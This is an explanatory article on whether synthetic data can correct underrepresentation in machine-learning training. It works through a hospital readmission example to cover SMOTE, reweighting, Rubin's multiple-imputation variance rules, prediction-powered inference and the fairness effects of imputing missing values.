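# Whether synthetic data can correct underrepresentation in AI training

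## What underrepresentation is and what added synthetic data can change

Machine-learning models usually work best on the kinds of people and situations that are common in their training data. Underrepresentation means that a group or a kind of situation has too few training examples for the model to work well on it. It can affect medical risk scores, face recognition systems and chatbots. Collecting more examples is slow, expensive and sometimes impossible, so developers often use synthetic data, which are examples produced by a model or simulator rather than recorded from the world. The model that produces them is called the generator, and adding its output to a real training set is called augmentation.

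Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will return as emergencies within a month of discharge. Its table holds 10,000 records, 9,900 from group A and 100 from group B, and 20 of the group B patients returned. A developer fits a generator and uses it to add 9,800 artificial group B patients, so each group now has 9,900 rows. Whether this improves the hospital's predictions for real group B patients depends on what was wrong originally, and "underrepresentation" can mean at least four faults.

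### Four faults under one word

The most obvious fault is that 100 records are too few to estimate much. The observed return rate in group B is 20%, but ordinary sampling error puts a 95% range of roughly 12% to 28% around it. The same 20% measured on 9,900 patients would have a range of about 19% to 21%. And the overall rate is the easy part, because the model has to learn how the risk varies with age, kidney function and much else, and the table may contain four group B patients over 75 with diabetes. Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, proved that for a broad family of problems with one rare class, even the best algorithm has a worst-case excess error of at least

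$$\frac{1}{600}\cdot\frac{1}{n_{\min}^{1/3}},$$

where $n_{\min}$ is the number of minority examples and excess error is error beyond what a perfect classifier would make. The bound itself is tiny. What matters is that the number of majority examples does not appear in it, and that halving it takes eight times as many minority examples. They proved a similar result for a rare group whose features barely overlap with the majority's. More real rows from group B cure this fault. Synthetic rows can help only if the generator carries knowledge about group B from somewhere else.

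A separate problem is that group B can have too little weight in the training objective. Training usually minimises the average error over all records, and group B supplies 1% of that average. A change that cuts group B's error rate by 10 points improves the average by 0.1 points. If the same change costs group A 0.2 points, the average gets worse, so training favours the model without the change. Extra rows can help here whether they are real, copied or synthetic, because they only need to increase group B's share of the average. But the weight matters only when improving results for one group worsens them for the other. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (Ma, Lyu and Zhang, 2026) analyses the effect of rebalancing for rare outcomes. If the model can represent the correct ranking of cases, rebalancing leaves the target ranking unchanged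 and can at most reduce random variation. If the model is too simple to be right everywhere, rebalancing can change where it makes mistakes and sometimes improve the ranking.

A sample can also be unlike the group it stands for. Perhaps all 100 group B patients came through one specialist clinic and were sicker than most. Synthetic rows modelled on them would describe that clinic's patients, however many rows were added. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes, 2026) discusses the hiring algorithm that Amazon trained on past résumés, most of them from men. The algorithm marked down résumés that showed the applicant was a woman. To generate the missing women's résumés, Amazon would have had to assume how many women its earlier decisions had unfairly left out, and whether women worth interviewing resemble the women, or the men, it had already hired. It could not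 have settled either point from the old résumés, so new rows could have helped only if those assumptions happened to be right.

The last fault is wrong labels. Suppose group B patients who relapse tend to go to a different hospital. The table then lists them as not having returned, and a generator fitted to it will reproduce the mistake in each new batch. Adding those rows to the training data gives the error more weight.

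### How a generator makes members of a group

A generator is a procedure that turns random numbers into plausible records. In a generative adversarial network, for instance, one neural network produces fake records and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. Training adjusts the first until the second can no longer reliably tell the difference. To get records for a particular group, the developer supplies the group label as an extra input during training, so that the network links "B" with the features of those 100 patients, then sets the input to "B" and draws as many records as needed. Where the 100 records leave gaps, the network fills them with patterns from group A or with patterns that its design makes likely.

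The most widely used method for tables is much simpler. SMOTE, which dates from 2002, picks a record $x_i$ from the scarce class, picks one of its nearest neighbours $x_j$ in the same class, and places a new record at a random point between them:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_i + \lambda\,(x_j - x_i), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

Interpolating between a patient aged 60 with a creatinine reading of 1.0 and one aged 70 with a reading of 2.0, with $\lambda = 0.3$, gives a patient aged 63 with a reading of 1.3. The method assumes that a person who falls between two group members is a typical member. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) counted more than 34,000 works citing the method.

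### The simple rivals

Two methods can make group B count for more without a generator. Reweighting multiplies each record's error by a factor, here about 0.5 for group A and 50 for group B, so that each group contributes half of the total. Kumar and Rose (2026) show in *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* that duplicating group B records until there are 9,900 has the same effect on average, because both methods minimise the plain average of the two groups' errors.

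Discarding majority records until the groups are equal can work well on large datasets, though in the hospital example it would leave just 200 patients. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, trained models to recognise blond hair in 162,770 celebrity photographs, of which only 1,387 showed blond men. Accuracy on the worst-served group was 79.7% with ordinary training, 84.3% with reweighting, 85.6% after discarding and 86.9% with the best specialised method. On a dataset of sentence pairs, however, the specialised method reached 78.0%, while reweighting and discarding both stayed below 70%.

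Collecting more data is the expensive option, but it is the only one of the four that adds information about group B. When Chatterji and colleagues added minority images to an unbalanced image dataset, accuracy rose sharply, while adding majority images made little difference.

Synthetic rows compete with reweighting more directly than their users may realise. Write $L_A$, $L_B$ and $L_{\text{syn}}$ for the model's average error on the real group A, real group B and synthetic records. After augmentation the hospital's training objective is

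$$\frac{9{,}900\,L_A + 100\,L_B + 9{,}800\,L_{\text{syn}}}{19{,}800}.$$

If the synthetic patients were statistically identical to the real ones in group B, this would reduce to half of $L_A$ plus half of $L_B$, which reweighting gives without synthetic data. Any difference from that sum is the generator's error. Hassanat, Tarawneh and Altarawneh (2026), in *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid*, derive the same split for rare classes and show that simple rescaling of the model's scores cannot remove the error.

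Experiments mostly agree. In simulations with two groups, Kumar and Rose found that when features predicted the outcome in the same way for both, every rebalancing method only added noise. When the relationship differed between the groups, reweighting, duplication and SMOTE all improved the ranking of the scarce group's cases, while CTGAN, a generative adversarial network for tabular data, helped much less. When they predicted deaths among patients in hospital with heart failure, no method consistently improved the ranking within racial and ethnic groups. CTGAN raised the share of deaths found in some groups by 4 to 13 percentage points at a fixed 50% cut-off, but this gain disappeared when they tuned the cut-off. Intharah and colleagues studied rare outcomes rather than rare groups. They found that class weights did as well as SMOTE with strong learners, and that tuning the cut-off without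 adding rows did better on a standard measure of balance between the classes.

### Where the generator's information comes from

*Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful way to sort these cases. It distinguishes the *base dataset*, which the developer already has, the *augmentation source*, which the generator draws on, and the *target population*, the people the finished model will be used on. Augmentation succeeds if a model trained on the base dataset plus synthetic data makes smaller errors on the target population than a model trained on the base dataset alone, whether or not the combined data are balanced.

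Bootstrapped augmentation generates synthetic data from the base dataset alone. External augmentation also draws on another source, such as another hospital's records, a model pre-trained on other data, or expert knowledge of causes.

A generator fitted only to the 100 group B records shows the limit of bootstrapped synthetic data most clearly. About 20% of the patients it produces will return. If the hospital adds 9,800 of them to its data, a naive calculation shrinks the uncertainty about group B's return rate from 8 percentage points either way to less than 1, although the synthetic patients add no new information about group B. If the true rate is 27%, the estimate from all 9,900 records will still be about 20%.

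Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi (2026), in *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge*, give the proof, which is short. Let $\theta$ stand for the unknown facts about group B, $X$ for the real records and $S$ for the synthetic ones. The probability of seeing both sets is

$$p(X, S \mid \theta) = p(X \mid \theta)\; p(S \mid X).$$

The second factor does not contain $\theta$, because once the developer has fitted the generator, its output depends only on the real records and chance. So the synthetic rows multiply the likelihood of every candidate $\theta$ by the same number, which leaves the best estimate and its uncertainty unchanged. In terms of Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity, $I_{X,S}(\theta) = I_X(\theta)$. *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) compares the process to enlarging a photograph, which adds pixels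 without increasing resolution. A generator fitted to all 10,000 records can carry over patterns from group A, but the prediction model already had those records.

Bootstrapped augmentation can still help. A flexible model trained on 100 patients may fit one patient's odd reading as if it were a general pattern, and adding slightly different synthetic records around each real one makes that less likely. Statisticians call this regularisation. It smooths the fit by pulling it towards an assumption, and it helps when the assumption is roughly true. Dale and colleagues give the example of rotating training images by 90 degrees, which adds the analyst's own knowledge that an object stays the same when turned. Kulynych and colleagues conclude from recent comparisons that bootstrapped augmentation does about as well as duplication or SMOTE, or modestly better.

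The developer also cannot validate the artificial patients by comparing them with the records they came from. That check is circular because an interpolated record lies between its two parents, so its nearest real neighbour is often one of them and it passes almost automatically. On a diabetes dataset, Hassanat and colleagues found that 30 of 91 generators passed this usual check, but none passed when the output was compared with real records withheld from the generator. Real minority records also fail this stricter test wherever the two classes overlap, so it measures something narrower than realism.

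The proof doesn't apply to external augmentation, because external augmentation brings in information from outside the original data. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) likewise holds that extra randomness adds no information, whereas an outside checker or reference can. Kulynych and colleagues point to image generators that follow instructions better after developers replace the sloppy captions in their training data with detailed ones from a separate captioning model. That model had learned from carefully written descriptions, which the original data lacked.

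Outside information also has to be relevant to the target population. Group B patients at another hospital may differ from those at this one, and a pre-trained model's representation of the group may be oversimplified and exaggerated, a risk that Kulynych and colleagues take seriously. Checking whether the information is relevant requires real records from the target population.

### Two ways to score the result

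The equal opportunity gap is the difference between two groups in the share of true positives that the model finds. Say that 1,000 group A patients and 50 group B patients in a test set really did return, and that the model flagged 800 of the first and 30 of the second. It found 80% and 60%, a gap of 20 points. The worst-group score is the model's performance on the group it serves worst, here 60%. (Many papers use accuracy for this score instead of the share of true positives found.)

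*Is Underrepresentation Overemphasized?* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) compared how scarcity and wrong labels affect the gap by deliberately damaging training sets and testing on undamaged data. In an income dataset, removing 80% of the women widened the gap from 8 points to 9, and removing all of them widened it to 21. Flipping the labels of a fifth of the high-earning women also widened it to 21. In chest X-rays, the gap between the sexes grew from 1 point to 6 when one sex was absent, and to 48 when all of that sex's positive labels were flipped. The experiments varied the share removed, and a fifth of a large group may still be thousands of people, so they probably understate the harm when a group has only 100 records. Still, they suggest that a developer should check the labels before turning to synthetic data.

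A smaller gap can also hide what happened to each group. Here are some models that might replace the hospital's first one:

| Model | Found in group A | Found in group B | Gap | Worst-group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 60% |
| Helps group B | 80% | 75% | 5 points | 75% |
| Harms group A | 60% | 60% | none | 60% |
| Harms both | 55% | 52% | 3 points | 52% |

If the gap between groups is the only measure, the model that harms group A scores better, even though it finds no additional patients in group B. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this levelling down in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. They object to making the better-off group worse off without helping the worse-off one, but not to trade-offs in which group B gains because group A gives something up. They propose that developers level up instead, by setting a minimum performance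 for every group. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) also notes that the mix of data that best reduces a disparity need not contain the same number of rows for each group.

Levelling down does occur in practice. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, tested several fairness methods on US census data, including one that sets a separate cut-off for each group to equalise error rates. This method lowered accuracy by 13.3 points both across the population and in the worst-served combination of race and sex. Part of the drop arises because plain accuracy is higher when a model guesses the more common outcome. With both outcomes weighted equally, the losses were 5.7 points across the population and 3.2 points in the worst-served group. Of the cases in which the method narrowed a race or sex gap, only 1.7% stayed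 within a point of the original model's accuracy, so a simple minimum accuracy requirement would have ruled out nearly all of them.

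## What imputation theory allows when data are missing

When a hospital adds 9,800 artificial patients to its table, it is filling in people it never observed. Statisticians call filling in unobserved values imputation, and their theory of it is decades older than today's generators. Most of the theory concerns gaps in otherwise complete rows, such as a blood test that nobody ordered. But its results also apply to people absent from the table, because each is a row with every value missing. The results concern whether the filled-in values can be right on average and how far an analyst can trust a table that contains them.

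### Why a value is missing

The statistician Donald Rubin sorted missing data by what determines whether a value is missing. For example, suppose a clinic scores each visitor's illness from 0 to 10 and wants to know the average score in its district. It has a register of everyone's age and group, but scores only for those who visit. If a computer fault erases one score in ten regardless of the patient, the remaining scores are still a fair sample of the visitors. Rubin called such values missing completely at random.

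Suppose instead that older people visit more often, but that among people of the same age, the ill and the healthy are equally likely to come. The visitors are then, on average, older than the district's population. The clinic can correct for this by estimating the average score at each age from the visitors and applying it to people of that age who stayed away. Statisticians call such values "missing at random" because, although the gaps follow a pattern, the pattern depends only on data the clinic has on record.

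Now suppose that people in group B come only when they are severely ill, perhaps because the clinic is far away. Whether a score is missing depends on the score itself, even among people of the same age. These values are missing not at random, and the clinic's own records can't fix that. Say that 1,000 people in group B live in the district, and that the 100 who visit have an average score of 8. If $\mu_{\text{away}}$ is the average among the other 900, the group's true average is

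$$\mu = 0.1 \times 8 + 0.9 \times \mu_{\text{away}}.$$

The group's average is 2.6 in a district where those 900 people average 2, and 5.3 in one where they average 5. The clinic could hold the same 100 records in both districts, so a generator fitted to those records, however good, would produce the same artificial patients in both and be wrong in at least one. In practice, using a generator to fill in the missing 900 amounts to assuming that they also average about 8, which the clinic has good reason to doubt.

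From the records alone, the group's average could lie anywhere between 0.8 and 9.8. Outside knowledge narrows the range. If the clinic knows that everyone in group B with a score above 7 comes in, the upper limit drops to 7.1. If it sends a nurse to score a random 50 of the people who stayed away, it gets a usable estimate of $\mu_{\text{away}}$. It could also borrow the pattern of mild illness from group A, which is reasonable if mild illness looks the same in both groups, but it would have to assume this because it has no mildly ill group B patients to check.

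The clinic can't tell from its records alone which kind of gap it has. Distinguishing data missing at random from data missing not at random requires knowledge of how the records came about, as Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023) explain in *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*. They also gather medical evidence that the gaps are often informative. Sicker patients have fuller records, a missing laboratory test often means a healthy result, and general practitioners are more likely to record a patient's weight if the patient is under- or overweight. Jeong, Wang and Calmon (2022), in *Fairness without Imputation*, say that most real patterns are missing not at random, even though theoretical work usually assumes one of the easier kinds.

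### Filling in once and filling in many times

Single imputation fills each gap with one value, often the average of the observed values. Using the average makes people look more alike than they are. Drawing values at random with the right spread avoids that, but ordinary software still treats the drawn values as measurements and reports too little uncertainty.

Multiple imputation, which Rubin set out in a 1987 book, keeps the uncertainty visible. The analyst fits a model to the observed data. A limited sample fits many slightly different versions of the model almost equally well, so the analyst draws one plausible version at random and uses it to draw a value for each gap. Repeating both draws $m$ times gives $m$ completed tables. The analyst runs the same calculation on each and averages the results. The variance of that average (its squared standard error) is

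$$T = W + \left(1 + \frac{1}{m}\right)B,$$

where $W$ is the average variance that the software reports for a single table, and $B$ is the variance of the $m$ estimates around their own average.

Suppose five completed tables give average blood pressures of 139, 139, 139, 140 and 143, and the software reports a variance of 4 for each average. The combined estimate is 140, with a within-table variance of $W = 4$ and a between-table variance of $B = 3$. Rubin's rule gives a total variance of $T = 4 + 1.2 \times 3 = 7.6$, so the standard error is 2.76. Someone who filled the gaps only once and used the software's variance would report a standard error of 2.00.

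$W$ is the uncertainty that would remain if nothing were missing, and $B$ is the uncertainty added by the missing data. The extra $B/m$ comes from using only five tables. With unlimited tables, $T$ would still be 7 and the standard error 2.65, so more computing power would remove very little of the uncertainty.

*Why and when multiple imputation works*, from a textbook by Stef van Buuren, gives the method's goal as an estimate that is unbiased and "confidence valid", meaning that a 95% interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time. The method isn't meant to guess each person's missing value correctly. The usual guarantees also require the values to be missing at random. For the clinic's group B, five completed tables would agree closely on an average near 8, so $B$ would be reassuringly small.

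### When every row is synthetic

In 1993 Rubin proposed that statistical agencies protect people's privacy by publishing imputed people instead of real ones. Reiter, in *Synthetic Data*, recalls that the idea met general disbelief, and that thirty years later it was becoming a staple of privacy protection. The agency treats everyone outside its survey as missing, imputes them, draws a new sample from the completed population, and repeats this $m$ times. For these fully synthetic tables, Raghunathan, Reiter and Rubin (2003), in *Multiple imputation for statistical disclosure limitation*, derived a different rule:

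$$T_{\text{full}} = \left(1 + \frac{1}{m}\right)B - W.$$

The rule subtracts $W$ because $B$ already includes the variation that $W$ measures. In ordinary multiple imputation, all the completed tables share the same real rows and differ only in the filled-in values. Fully synthetic tables each contain different people, so their estimates vary partly because the agency's survey was limited and partly because each table is a fresh random sample. $W$ measures the variation from this fresh sampling.

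Suppose the original survey had a variance of 4 and each synthetic table is as large as that survey. Then $W$ is about 4 and $B$ about 8, so five tables give $1.2 \times 8 - 4 = 5.6$. As the agency releases more tables, the result falls towards the original survey's variance of 4, but never below it.

Using the wrong rule can give a negative variance, which is impossible. On the blood pressure figures, the fully synthetic rule gives $1.2 \times 3 - 4 = -0.4$. Chance can also push the result below zero when the tables really are fully synthetic, and *Advancing Microdata Privacy Protection* (2023) points to an alternative that avoids this. *Inference for Partially Synthetic, Public Use Microdata Sets* (Reiter, 2003) derived another rule, $W + B/m$, for agencies that keep the surveyed people and replace only some sensitive values. It gives 4.6 on the same figures. The agency had the real values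 and chose which to replace, so this rule doesn't have to allow for an unknown reason for the gaps.

Rubin's original rule covers the case where a developer keeps the 100 real group B patients and adds artificial ones. The real rows stay the same in every completed table, and the artificial rows represent people nobody measured.

Reiter's simulations also show that the accuracy of the results depends heavily on the data used to model the missing values. Each run drew 100 values from a distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, deleted those above 10, and imputed replacements. When the replacements came from a model of the deleted values only, the 95% intervals contained the true mean 94.5% of the time. When they came from a model of all 100 values, the estimated mean dropped to about −2.4 and the intervals contained the true mean 20.7% of the time. Reiter could model the deleted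 values separately because he had generated them, but the clinic has no scores for the people who stayed away.

### Relationships that the filling-in model leaves out

Even when values are missing at random, the imputation model can weaken the pattern that a later analysis is meant to measure. Suppose group B's average blood pressure is truly 10 points above group A's, and half of group B's readings are missing. If the imputation model ignores group, and nearly all its data come from group A, the imputed readings will average about the same as group A's. The measured difference between the groups will then be about 5 points instead of 10.

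Meng (1994), in *Multiple-Imputation Inferences with Uncongenial Sources of Input*, introduced the word congeniality for the agreement that is missing here. Roughly, the model that fills the gaps must contain the relationships that the later analysis studies. Different people often do the imputation and the analysis, so this agreement can easily be missing. Xie and Meng, in *Dissecting Multiple Imputation from a Multi-Phase Inference Perspective*, distinguish the process that produced the data from the imputer's model and the analyst's model, and study what happens when these conflict. Meng suggests that an analyst who wants to try another assumption about why values are missing could reweight the completed tables instead of imputing everything again. The clinic could use this to see how its conclusions change if the group B people who stayed away are healthier than its visitors.

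Modern generators can badly distort the relationships between variables. Decruyenaere, Decruyenaere and colleagues (2023), in *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal*, simulated patients whose risk of death depended on age, disease stage and treatment in a known way, then generated synthetic tables from samples of 50 to 5,000. CTGAN, the neural generator that Kumar and Rose tested, reproduced the average age to within 1% but removed about 98% of the effect of age on death, even with 5,000 real records. Synthpop, a program that generates each column by regression on earlier ones, reproduced the same effect to within about 3%. Synthpop had an advantage, however, because the researchers had specified which variables depended on which. They suspect that part of CTGAN's failure came from tuning it on a score that compares one column at a time and so ignores relationships between columns.

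Synthetic data may misrepresent the relationships that distinguish a scarce group from others. If kidney function predicts emergencies differently in group B but the generator has reproduced group A's pattern, a model trained on the combined table will learn about group B from 9,800 synthetic rows with the wrong pattern and 100 real rows with the right one.

### False precision from added rows

In the best case for the generator, the 100 real values are a fair sample of group B with a standard deviation of 10, and the generator reproduces their distribution perfectly. The standard error of the average is $10/\sqrt{100} = 1$. After the developer adds 9,900 generated values, ordinary software computes a standard error of $10/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.1$. But, as with the hospital's return rate, the generated values repeat any error in the real ones. The table gives the result for different numbers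 of added rows.

| Generated values added | Standard error reported | Actual standard error | How often a "95%" interval contains the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 95% |
| 100 | 0.71 | 1.12 | 78% |
| 900 | 0.32 | 1.04 | 45% |
| 9,900 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 15% |

The first 100 generated values make the estimate slightly worse because they add random noise. With more generated rows, that noise averages out and the actual error returns to its starting value of 1.

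Rubin's rule gives the right answer here if the developer applies it properly. Each completed table needs its own plausible version of the generator, with the average varying from version to version with a standard error of 1. Then $W = 0.01$ and $B = 0.99$, and with many tables $T = 1$. A developer who fits one generator and samples from it five times gets a $B$ of about 0.01 and a standard error of about 0.15, which is still far too small. Sampling several synthetic datasets from the same trained network is therefore not multiple imputation, because it leaves out the uncertainty about whether the network is right, which is most of the total.

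Decruyenaere and colleagues measured the problem on real data. They treated 45,222 census records as the whole population, repeatedly drew 5,000 of them, and generated 5,000 synthetic records from each draw. Their synthetic tables replaced the real ones instead of adding to them, so the numbers don't carry over directly to augmentation. But the same mistake is at work, since the software treats generated people as observed ones. The intervals for average age should have contained the true value 95% of the time:

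| Source of the 5,000 records | Ordinary interval | Corrected interval |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 95.5% | not needed |
| Synthpop | 83.5% | 95.0% |
| CTGAN | 12.2% | 13.2% |

The correction multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{1 + k/n}$, for $k$ synthetic rows generated from $n$ real ones. When $k = n$, simple theory predicts that uncorrected intervals will contain the truth 83% of the time, almost exactly what Synthpop produced. CTGAN's result is much worse than this theory can explain. Decruyenaere and colleagues trace it to the way flexible generators learn, because training balances the generator's errors against an overall criterion that doesn't ensure the accuracy of any particular average or regression coefficient. They didn't test diffusion models or language models, but they expect the same problem there.

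A follow-up, *Debiasing Synthetic Data Generated by Deep Generative Models* (Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues, 2024), found that collecting more real data may not help such a generator. The error in an average should shrink in proportion to $n^{-0.5}$, so four times the data halves it. For average age in CTGAN's output, the estimated rate was $n^{-0.01}$, which means practically no improvement between 50 and 5,000 records.

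In their repair for an average, the developer generates a million artificial people, compares their average age with that of the real sample, and shifts every synthetic age by the difference. This restored the exponent to 0.50 and brought the intervals' coverage close to 95%. In a test on records from a large stroke trial, 7 of the first 15 intervals from uncorrected synthetic data missed the true effect of aspirin on deaths, and none did after the repair. But the repair requires the real data, and the developer must know in advance which quantity the analyst will study. Even then, the variance of the average is $(1/k + 1/n)\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the values, so with 100 real patients the standard error cannot fall below $\sigma/10$, however many synthetic patients are added.

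### Using real labels to correct model-made ones

Models can legitimately add precision when part of the data is real. Suppose the hospital has records for 10,000 group B patients but has followed up only 100 of them to measure an outcome, such as a score for quality of life. A model trained elsewhere can predict the outcome for the other 9,900. Treating those predictions as measurements would bring back the false precision, along with whatever bias the model has. Prediction-powered inference uses the 100 measured outcomes to estimate the bias and remove it:

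$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(y_j - f(x_j)\bigr).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's prediction for a patient with record $x$, $N$ is the number of patients without a measured outcome, and $y_j$ is the measured outcome of patient $j$ among the $n$ patients who have one. If the predictions average 52, and are 3 points too high on average among the 100 patients with measured outcomes, the corrected estimate is 49.

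The gain depends on how accurate the predictions are. If the standard deviation is 10 for outcomes and 5 for prediction errors, the standard error falls from 1 to about 0.5, as if the hospital had followed up nearly 400 patients. If the predictions are no better than guessing the average, the standard error stays at 1. The 9,900 records belong to real people, whose ages and test results carry information about group B that invented rows would lack.

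Kulynych and colleagues contrast this with a proposal to rescue clinical trials that recruited too few patients by adding artificial "digital twins" of the participants. Standard analysis of the mixed data doesn't guarantee valid conclusions, and researchers can't check the estimate because the true treatment effect is unknown. Other researchers predicted missing outcomes for real trial participants and corrected the predictions as described above, which increased statistical power and kept the guarantee of validity. The guarantee covers only certain quantities, such as averages, quantiles and some regression coefficients. Valid intervals also don't ensure a more accurate estimate, and methods for fully synthetic rows are recent.

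The measured outcomes also have to come from a representative sample of the group being estimated. If the model overestimates by 3 points in group B and is accurate in group A, a correction averaged over a sample that is 1% group B will move the estimate by 0.03 points. The hospital needs outcomes from group B, and if it measures them only for severely ill patients, the correction will be right only for those patients. The same condition would apply to survey answers simulated by a language model.

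### How imputation errors differ between groups

Often the developer wants a prediction model, and intervals matter less than who gets the worse guesses. Jeong and colleagues argue that a model trained on imputed data can inherit the imputation's unfairness. They consider the simplest case, in which values are missing completely at random within each group and one constant fills every gap. With the best possible constant, the difference between the two groups' average squared errors is

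$$\bigl|(p_B - p_A)(m_B - m_A)^2 + (v_A - v_B)\bigr|,$$

where $p$ is each group's share of the missing values, $m$ its mean and $v$ its variance. Suppose group A has 90% of the missing values, the group means differ by 4 and the variances are equal. The best constant then lies 0.4 from group A's mean and 3.6 from group B's. Squaring these distances adds 0.16 to group A's error and 12.96 to group B's. The constant minimises the total error, and it does so by serving the group with more gaps.

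Unfairness can also arise after training, if the people who use the model fill in missing values differently from the people who trained it. Jeong and colleagues prove that no imputation method ensures fairness for every later prediction task.

Filling each group's gaps from that group's own data works when values are missing at random within groups, but Jeanselme and colleagues prove that it can backfire when they aren't. In the clinic example, group B's visitors average 8. If visitors from both groups together average 5 and the absent members of group B average 4, filling group B's gaps with its visitors' average overestimates the missing values by 4 points, while using the overall average overestimates them by only 1. The group-specific method is worse whenever the missing values are closer to the overall observed average than to the group's own, and the clinic can't find out whether they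 are without measuring some of them.

To see how this affects predictions, Jeanselme and colleagues simulated 100,000 patients from a majority group and 1,000 from a minority group. Two measurements predicted a disease, but their relationship to it differed between the groups. The researchers deleted some values of one measurement in three ways, filled the gaps with several methods, trained a simple model on each completed table, and repeated everything 100 times. They scored each model by AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen patient with the disease above one without it.

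When minority patients lost values at random, as they might with poor access to care, group-specific filling was clearly better: using the minority's own average instead of the overall one changed the minority's AUC by more than 0.1. When missingness depended on the other measurement, as it would under a testing guideline, group-specific filling lowered the overall imputation error but widened the gap in error between the groups. When high values went missing, filling with the minority's own average increased the minority's imputation error. In this case, a more sophisticated multiple-imputation method also produced a wider AUC gap when it used group membership than when it ignored it. In all three cases, overall AUC was about the same for every method, so a developer who checked only overall performance would have had no reason to prefer one.

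The simulation used artificial groups, but the choice of method also mattered in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care records. Jeanselme and colleagues predicted short-term survival for 36,296 patients from 67 laboratory tests, many of them missing, and assumed that the hospital could prioritize 30% of patients. Filling gaps with the overall average gave an AUC of 0.745, and filling them with separate averages for Black and non-Black patients gave 0.744. With the overall average, the model missed a smaller share of high-risk patients among Black patients than among others, but with separate averages it missed a larger share. Nobody could have predicted this reversal from the AUCs, which were nearly identical. These results come from one database and one simple model, so they don't show that either method is better in general.

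Some of the damage comes from hiding which values were missing. Skipping a question about drinking can be a sign of heavy drinking, for example, but a filled-in table no longer shows who skipped it. Feng, Calmon and Wang (2023) prove in *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values* that when missingness helps predict the outcome, imputing values before training can lower the best accuracy achievable under a fairness constraint, regardless of the imputation method or the amount of data. In their experiments, adding a column that marks which values were missing consistently gave a better combination of fairness and accuracy than imputation alone.

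Jeanselme and colleagues got more mixed results from the same technique. In the simulation, the extra columns helped when high values were missing but hurt the minority when its values were missing at random. This may be because the columns then carried no useful signal and 1,000 patients were too few for the model to learn to ignore them. In the intensive care data, the columns raised overall AUC from about 0.73 to 0.78 but widened the AUC gaps between women and men and between publicly and privately insured patients.

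## Balancing a table of records with synthetic rows

A developer who wants predictions may not mind that synthetic rows make a table look more precise than it is, if they improve the model's decisions. Ma, Zhang and Zhang make the strongest theoretical case that synthetic rows can do this, in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*. They prove that, under several conditions, adding synthetic rows until a table's groups and outcomes are equally common narrows the equal opportunity gap, which is the difference between groups in true positive rate.

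### Four cells and two causes of a gap

The theory divides the training table into four cells by group and outcome. Suppose that half of the hospital's group A patients returned as emergencies, along with 20 of its 100 group B patients:

| | Returned | Did not return |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 4,950 | 4,950 |
| Group B | 20 | 80 |

The model uses each patient's medical record but not their group, and flags anyone whose estimated risk is at least 50%. For most of their argument, Ma, Zhang and Zhang assume that the model has learned the training distribution perfectly, so the gap they describe comes from the mix of patients in the table and would remain however large the table grew.

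One cause is a difference in base rates. The odds of returning are 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B, so the odds ratio, OR, is 4. To equalise the rates, the hospital would add 60 returning group B patients, giving the group 80 with each outcome. If the new patients follow the same distribution as the real ones, the log-odds of the model's estimate for a patient with record $x$ rise by

$$\text{shift} = \log\bigl(1 + (\mathrm{OR} - 1)\,\omega(x)\bigr),$$

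where $\omega(x)$ is group B's share of the returning patients with that record.

The formula can be derived by counting patients. Adding the 60 patients multiplies the number of returning patients in group B by 4 and leaves the other three cells unchanged. In a set of 70 patients with similar records, if 10 from each group returned and the other 50 did not, the true risk is 20 in 70, or 29%. After the additions, the table holds 10 + 40 = 50 such patients who returned and 50 who did not, so the model estimates a risk of 50%. In the formula, $\omega = 0.5$ and the shift is $\log 2.5$, which takes the odds from 0.4 to 1.

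The model now flags these 70 patients, including 20 who will return and whom it used to miss. Ten of the 20 are in group B, where they make up half of all returning patients, so that group's true positive rate rises by 50 percentage points. The other ten are in group A, where they raise the rate by only 0.2 points. But the model also flags the 50 who will not return, and it gives all 70 a risk of 50% when their actual risk is 29%. The benefit here depends on that error, because accurate estimates would have left these patients below the cut-off.

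The other cause is a difference in group size. If $w$ is group B's share of the table, and each group keeps its own base rate as $w$ changes, the log-odds change at the rate

$$\frac{g_A(x)\,g_B(x)\,\bigl(\eta_B(x) - \eta_A(x)\bigr)}{q_w(x,0)\,q_w(x,1)}.$$

$g_A$ and $g_B$ measure how common the record is in each group, $\eta_A$ and $\eta_B$ are the groups' chances of returning given that record, and the two terms in the denominator measure how common the record is together with each outcome. Only the bracketed term can be negative, so adding ordinary members of group B raises the estimate for a record if group B patients with that record are more likely to return than group A patients with the same record, and lowers it if they are less likely to.

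Suppose group B makes up 10% of patients in another table. A hundred patients have identical records: 90 from group A, of whom 60% return, and 10 from group B, of whom 30% return. Since 57 of the 100 return, the model estimates a 57% chance of return for each patient and flags them all. The developer then adds perfectly realistic synthetic members of group B until the groups are equal in size. Now 90 people from each group have this record, and 81 of the 180 return, so the estimate drops to 45%. The model stops flagging this record and misses the three returning group B patients it used to flag.

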